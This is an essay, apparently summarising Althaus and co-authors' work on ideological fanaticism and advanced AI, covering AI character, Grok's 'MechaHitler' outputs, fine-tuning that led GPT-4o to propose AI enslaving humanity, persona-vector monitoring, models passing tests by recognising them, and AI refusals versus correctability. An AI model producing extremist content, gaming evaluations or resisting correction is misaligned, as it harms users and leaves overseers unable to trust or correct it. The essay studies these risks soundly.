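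Another proposal is to teach and defend classical liberalism, meaning free debate, individual rights and the separation of powers. In a 2011 experiment, Donald Green and colleagues gave extra lessons on constitutional rights to some of 59 American high-school classes. These students learned more about civil liberties than those in ordinary classes, but did not become more supportive of those liberties.

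### Fanatical traits in AI systems

How much an AI's character matters depends on how much freedom the AI has. A perfectly obedient system would do what a fanatic told it, whatever its character. An AI adviser could improve his judgement or flatter him into worse decisions, depending on its character. If AI systems escaped human control altogether, their character might matter more than anything else. Althaus and co-authors argue that a universe full of wise and compassionate AIs would contain far less suffering than one full of AIs that resembled Stalin, even if humans controlled neither.

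In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the instructions that Grok received with each post. The new instructions were to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist, and not to worry about offending people. The company removed these instructions and apologised.

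If that explanation is right, Grok was imitating fanatics and would have imitated someone else if the posts had been different. This is somewhat reassuring, but a chatbot that imitates its users' zeal could still make them more certain and more hateful. The episode also shows that a model could pass every test under one set of instructions and fail after someone rewrote them, so testers would have to repeat their tests after each change.

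Training can also produce such traits by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples had no political content, but the model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. Some answers praised Nazis, and others proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

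Researchers have started to measure character from the inside. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described "persona vectors", which they found by prompting a model to show a trait or its opposite and recording its internal activity each time:

persona vector = average activity when the model shows the trait − average activity when it does not

The further a model's activity moves in this direction, the more likely its next answer is to show the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model in use, or to find training examples that would push it toward the trait. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts, in two fairly small models. Their definition of "evil" is closer to malevolence than to fanaticism, but the method needs only a description of a trait, so someone could try it with dogmatism or hatred of outsiders.

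A test for fanaticism in AI models could adapt the questions that would reveal the triad in people, for instance by checking whether a model revises its opinions when the evidence changes. A 2025 research agenda by Taylor, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists related traits that could lead AI systems into terrible conflicts, such as spite and a readiness to punish harshly or make large threats. A model should not fail the test for playing a fanatic in a story, and a capable model may pass only because it recognises that it is being tested.

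Althaus and co-authors hope that companies would hold back models that did badly, that regulators would set minimum standards, and that customers would go elsewhere. Grok's case is discouraging about customers. Less than a week after its outburst, xAI announced a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Three of its competitors received similar contracts.

### Teaching an AI humility

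Althaus and co-authors advise against removing books like *Mein Kampf* from an AI's training data to keep it from learning fanaticism. They argue that such filtering works poorly even for narrow subjects and would give developers an excuse to censor whatever they disliked. An AI also has to understand a conspiracy theory to talk someone out of it. Althaus and co-authors would rather add texts that show impartiality and compassion, and then train the model on explicit principles, such as Claude's constitution, which they think is particularly promising.

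Under the constitution, Claude should treat moral questions as open and approach them with humility. It should also keep to a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, even when it cannot answer an argument for breaking them. These prohibitions closely resemble sacred values as Katsafanas understands them, because no competing benefit or argument is supposed to change Claude's mind.

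Because these prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions, they aren't fanatical. Claude must not help build a biological weapon, but it has no duty to do whatever it takes to stop others from building one. A person who would never torture anyone for any reason is similarly inflexible and similarly safe to live with. Being certain of such a limit on one's own conduct seems much less dangerous than being certain how other people must live.

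The same training method would work for worse principles. DeepSeek's models already avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes, and a theocracy could write its own AI constitution. Good character in one company's AI therefore protects its users, but it protects others only if that company or developers with similar aims stay ahead.

### Rules for a world with advanced AI

The provision Althaus and co-authors most want in any future constitution is a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering. The United Nations convention against torture, which more than 170 states have joined, is a precedent. Many of those states still torture people, mostly because their own police and courts are supposed to enforce the rule. AI systems that refused to break the ban could be more reliable than police, provided that outsiders could check what the systems were doing.

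Checking would be hard if the victims were digital minds. A prison camp shows up on satellite photographs, but a data centre full of suffering minds might look like any other. Inspectors would need to know what its computers were running, which governments and companies would want to keep secret. They would also need to judge whether the programs could suffer. Distance would make checking harder still, since a report from even the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive.

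Whoever first builds superintelligent AI will have great influence over such rules. This is a reason to seek promises early, while none of the competitors knows who will win and each has something to fear from the others. The winner might still break those promises, but would at least lose some trust by doing so.

The ban is also the simplest way to limit what fanatics may decide. Althaus and co-authors have not finished designing a system that would stop fanatics from ruling their own territory as they like and also keep them from bargaining with a bloc of votes. One possibility is to let communities govern themselves, as long as anyone may leave and a few prohibitions can't be removed by any vote. The right to leave would not help someone designed to want to stay, though it would help a dissident who could reach the border.

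### Export controls and a lead for democracies

Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The United States has used this to restrict what China can buy. The Commerce Department issued the main export rules in October 2022. Althaus and co-authors attribute the restrictions mainly to the CHIPS Act of the same year, but that law mostly subsidises American chip factories.

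The authors remain optimistic about export controls on chips and compare them with those on uranium, which helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. The comparison is imperfect because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed little, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. DeepSeek came close to the best American models despite the controls, although its founder has said a shortage of chips holds the company back.

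American policy has not consistently followed this advice. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Althaus and co-authors would also keep the largest data centres out of autocracies, where the government could seize them. Yet in May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the American government's support.

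Proponents of the fanaticism view give only qualified support to controls aimed at China, because they do not count China among the clearly fanatical states. The controls would help if China later came under fanatical rule or passed its technology to such a regime, but hostility between the great powers could make both more likely. While losing the Second World War, Germany shared rocket and jet designs with Japan and tried to send it uranium. A country losing a contest over AI might likewise share its technology with allies.

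Wars also produce fanatics. By a crude count in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. The figure is less striking if it counts the Cold War as a great-power conflict, because the great powers would then have been in conflict for about half of those years.

The case for export controls depends on how much they raise the risk of war, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the controls lower the chance of a fanatical government getting powerful AI from 3% to 2%, and that a great-power war would create a 20% chance of the same outcome. The controls then do more good than harm only if they raise the probability of war by less than 5 percentage points (0.01 ÷ 0.20). Counting the people the war would kill would lower that threshold. Supporters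 can reply that weakness raises the risk of war too, as Britain found after giving way to Hitler at Munich in 1938.

### Pressure on illiberal states

Outside pressure has worked best on countries that wanted something from the outsiders and whose people could vote. In 1997 the European Union left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks with former communist countries, largely because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's treatment of his opponents. He lost power after an election the next year. Such pressure is less likely to work on North Korea, whose rulers are not seeking to join a group like the EU and cannot be voted out.

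Harsher methods have often backfired. The United States helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953, and Iranians' resentment of the coup later helped the clerics take power in 1979. The United States also armed Islamist rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and some of those rebels later joined the Taliban or al-Qaeda. Althaus and co-authors therefore prefer cooperation where possible.

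One gentler method is to make it easier for skilled people to leave autocracies for democracies. Every engineer who moves strengthens the democracy and weakens the autocracy, and usually gains from the move. But some may be spies, and the people most eager to leave might otherwise have pressed for reform at home.

### Who decides who is a fanatic

A campaign against fanatics can easily become fanatical. Eurozine's *Fanaticism*, an essay on the history of the concept, describes Luther's attacks on rival reformers as "fanatical anti-fanaticism". When he urged people to kill the rebellious peasants, he was certain he was right, saw his opponents as servants of the devil and accepted almost any means of stopping them. The princes killed tens of thousands of peasants in 1525, though they would likely have done so without his encouragement.

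Cassam (2021) distinguishes fanaticism from radicalism, which offers some protection against misuse of the word "fanatic". On his account the abolitionists were radicals, and those who proudly called themselves fanatics were mistaken. The distinction helps a careful judge, but John C. Calhoun would have denied that the abolitionists were merely radicals.

West Germany is an example of a democracy that tried to apply such distinctions. In 1972 its federal and state leaders agreed to keep enemies of the constitution out of public employment. Officials then checked about 3.5 million people and rejected roughly 1,250 applicants, most of them on the left and many of them teachers. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state of Lower Saxony had violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a language teacher. The state had dismissed her for her work in the Communist Party, although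 nobody had found fault with her teaching.

Even a good test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose a company screens 1,000 employees, 20 of whom are fanatics, with a test that identifies 90% of fanatics and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag 18 fanatics and 49 other people. No test this good exists. Althaus and co-authors consider most current measures of malevolent traits almost useless for screening. They doubt that anyone could develop a cheat-proof test in time, and they do not expect companies or governments to adopt one. They suggest developers might at least screen the people who rate an AI's answers during its training.

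Several of their safeguards concern attitudes. They warn readers against black-and-white thinking about fanatics, point out that many fanatics can reform, and would protect even fanatics from acts they find abhorrent. This advice is sensible, but Luther could have agreed with all of it and still decided that it didn't apply to peasants. It is harder to convince oneself to ignore the institutional safeguards they take from classical liberalism, such as independent courts and free speech.

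One reader of their work argued that limiting everyone's power would be safer than filtering people by belief. A rule against torture requires a court to decide what somebody did, which is much easier than deciding what kind of person he is. But courts usually act after the harm, and a fanatic with a powerful enough AI might need only one chance, so someone still has to decide beforehand whom to trust with such a system. If open-mindedness is part of that decision, the people deciding should have to give reasons, allow appeals and meet the same standard themselves.

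### What changes in the order of priorities

Althaus and co-authors are most hopeful about work to prevent AI-enabled coups, control access to computing power, keep AI systems free of fanaticism, and design rules that fanatics could not exploit. They expect less from attempts to remove the causes of fanaticism, such as poverty, trauma and humiliation, because these are hard to change with present methods. People who put institutions first would support much of this work, but they would probably give top priority to designing checks on power and worry less about an AI's opinions.

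The fanaticism view makes the largest difference to what people want from alignment research. Since an obedient AI is only as safe as its owner, better security and protection against coups should come before, or at least alongside, a method for making AI perfectly obedient.

Protecting against fanatics also calls for a less obedient AI than protecting against misaligned AI does. An AI that refuses some orders is a safeguard against a fanatical owner, but if its values are wrong, its refusals could stop decent people from correcting it. Anthropic tries to address both risks in its constitution, which lets Claude decline to take part in something it thinks wrong but forbids it to lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. A fanatic who had stolen the weights could take advantage of those prohibitions to retrain Claude.
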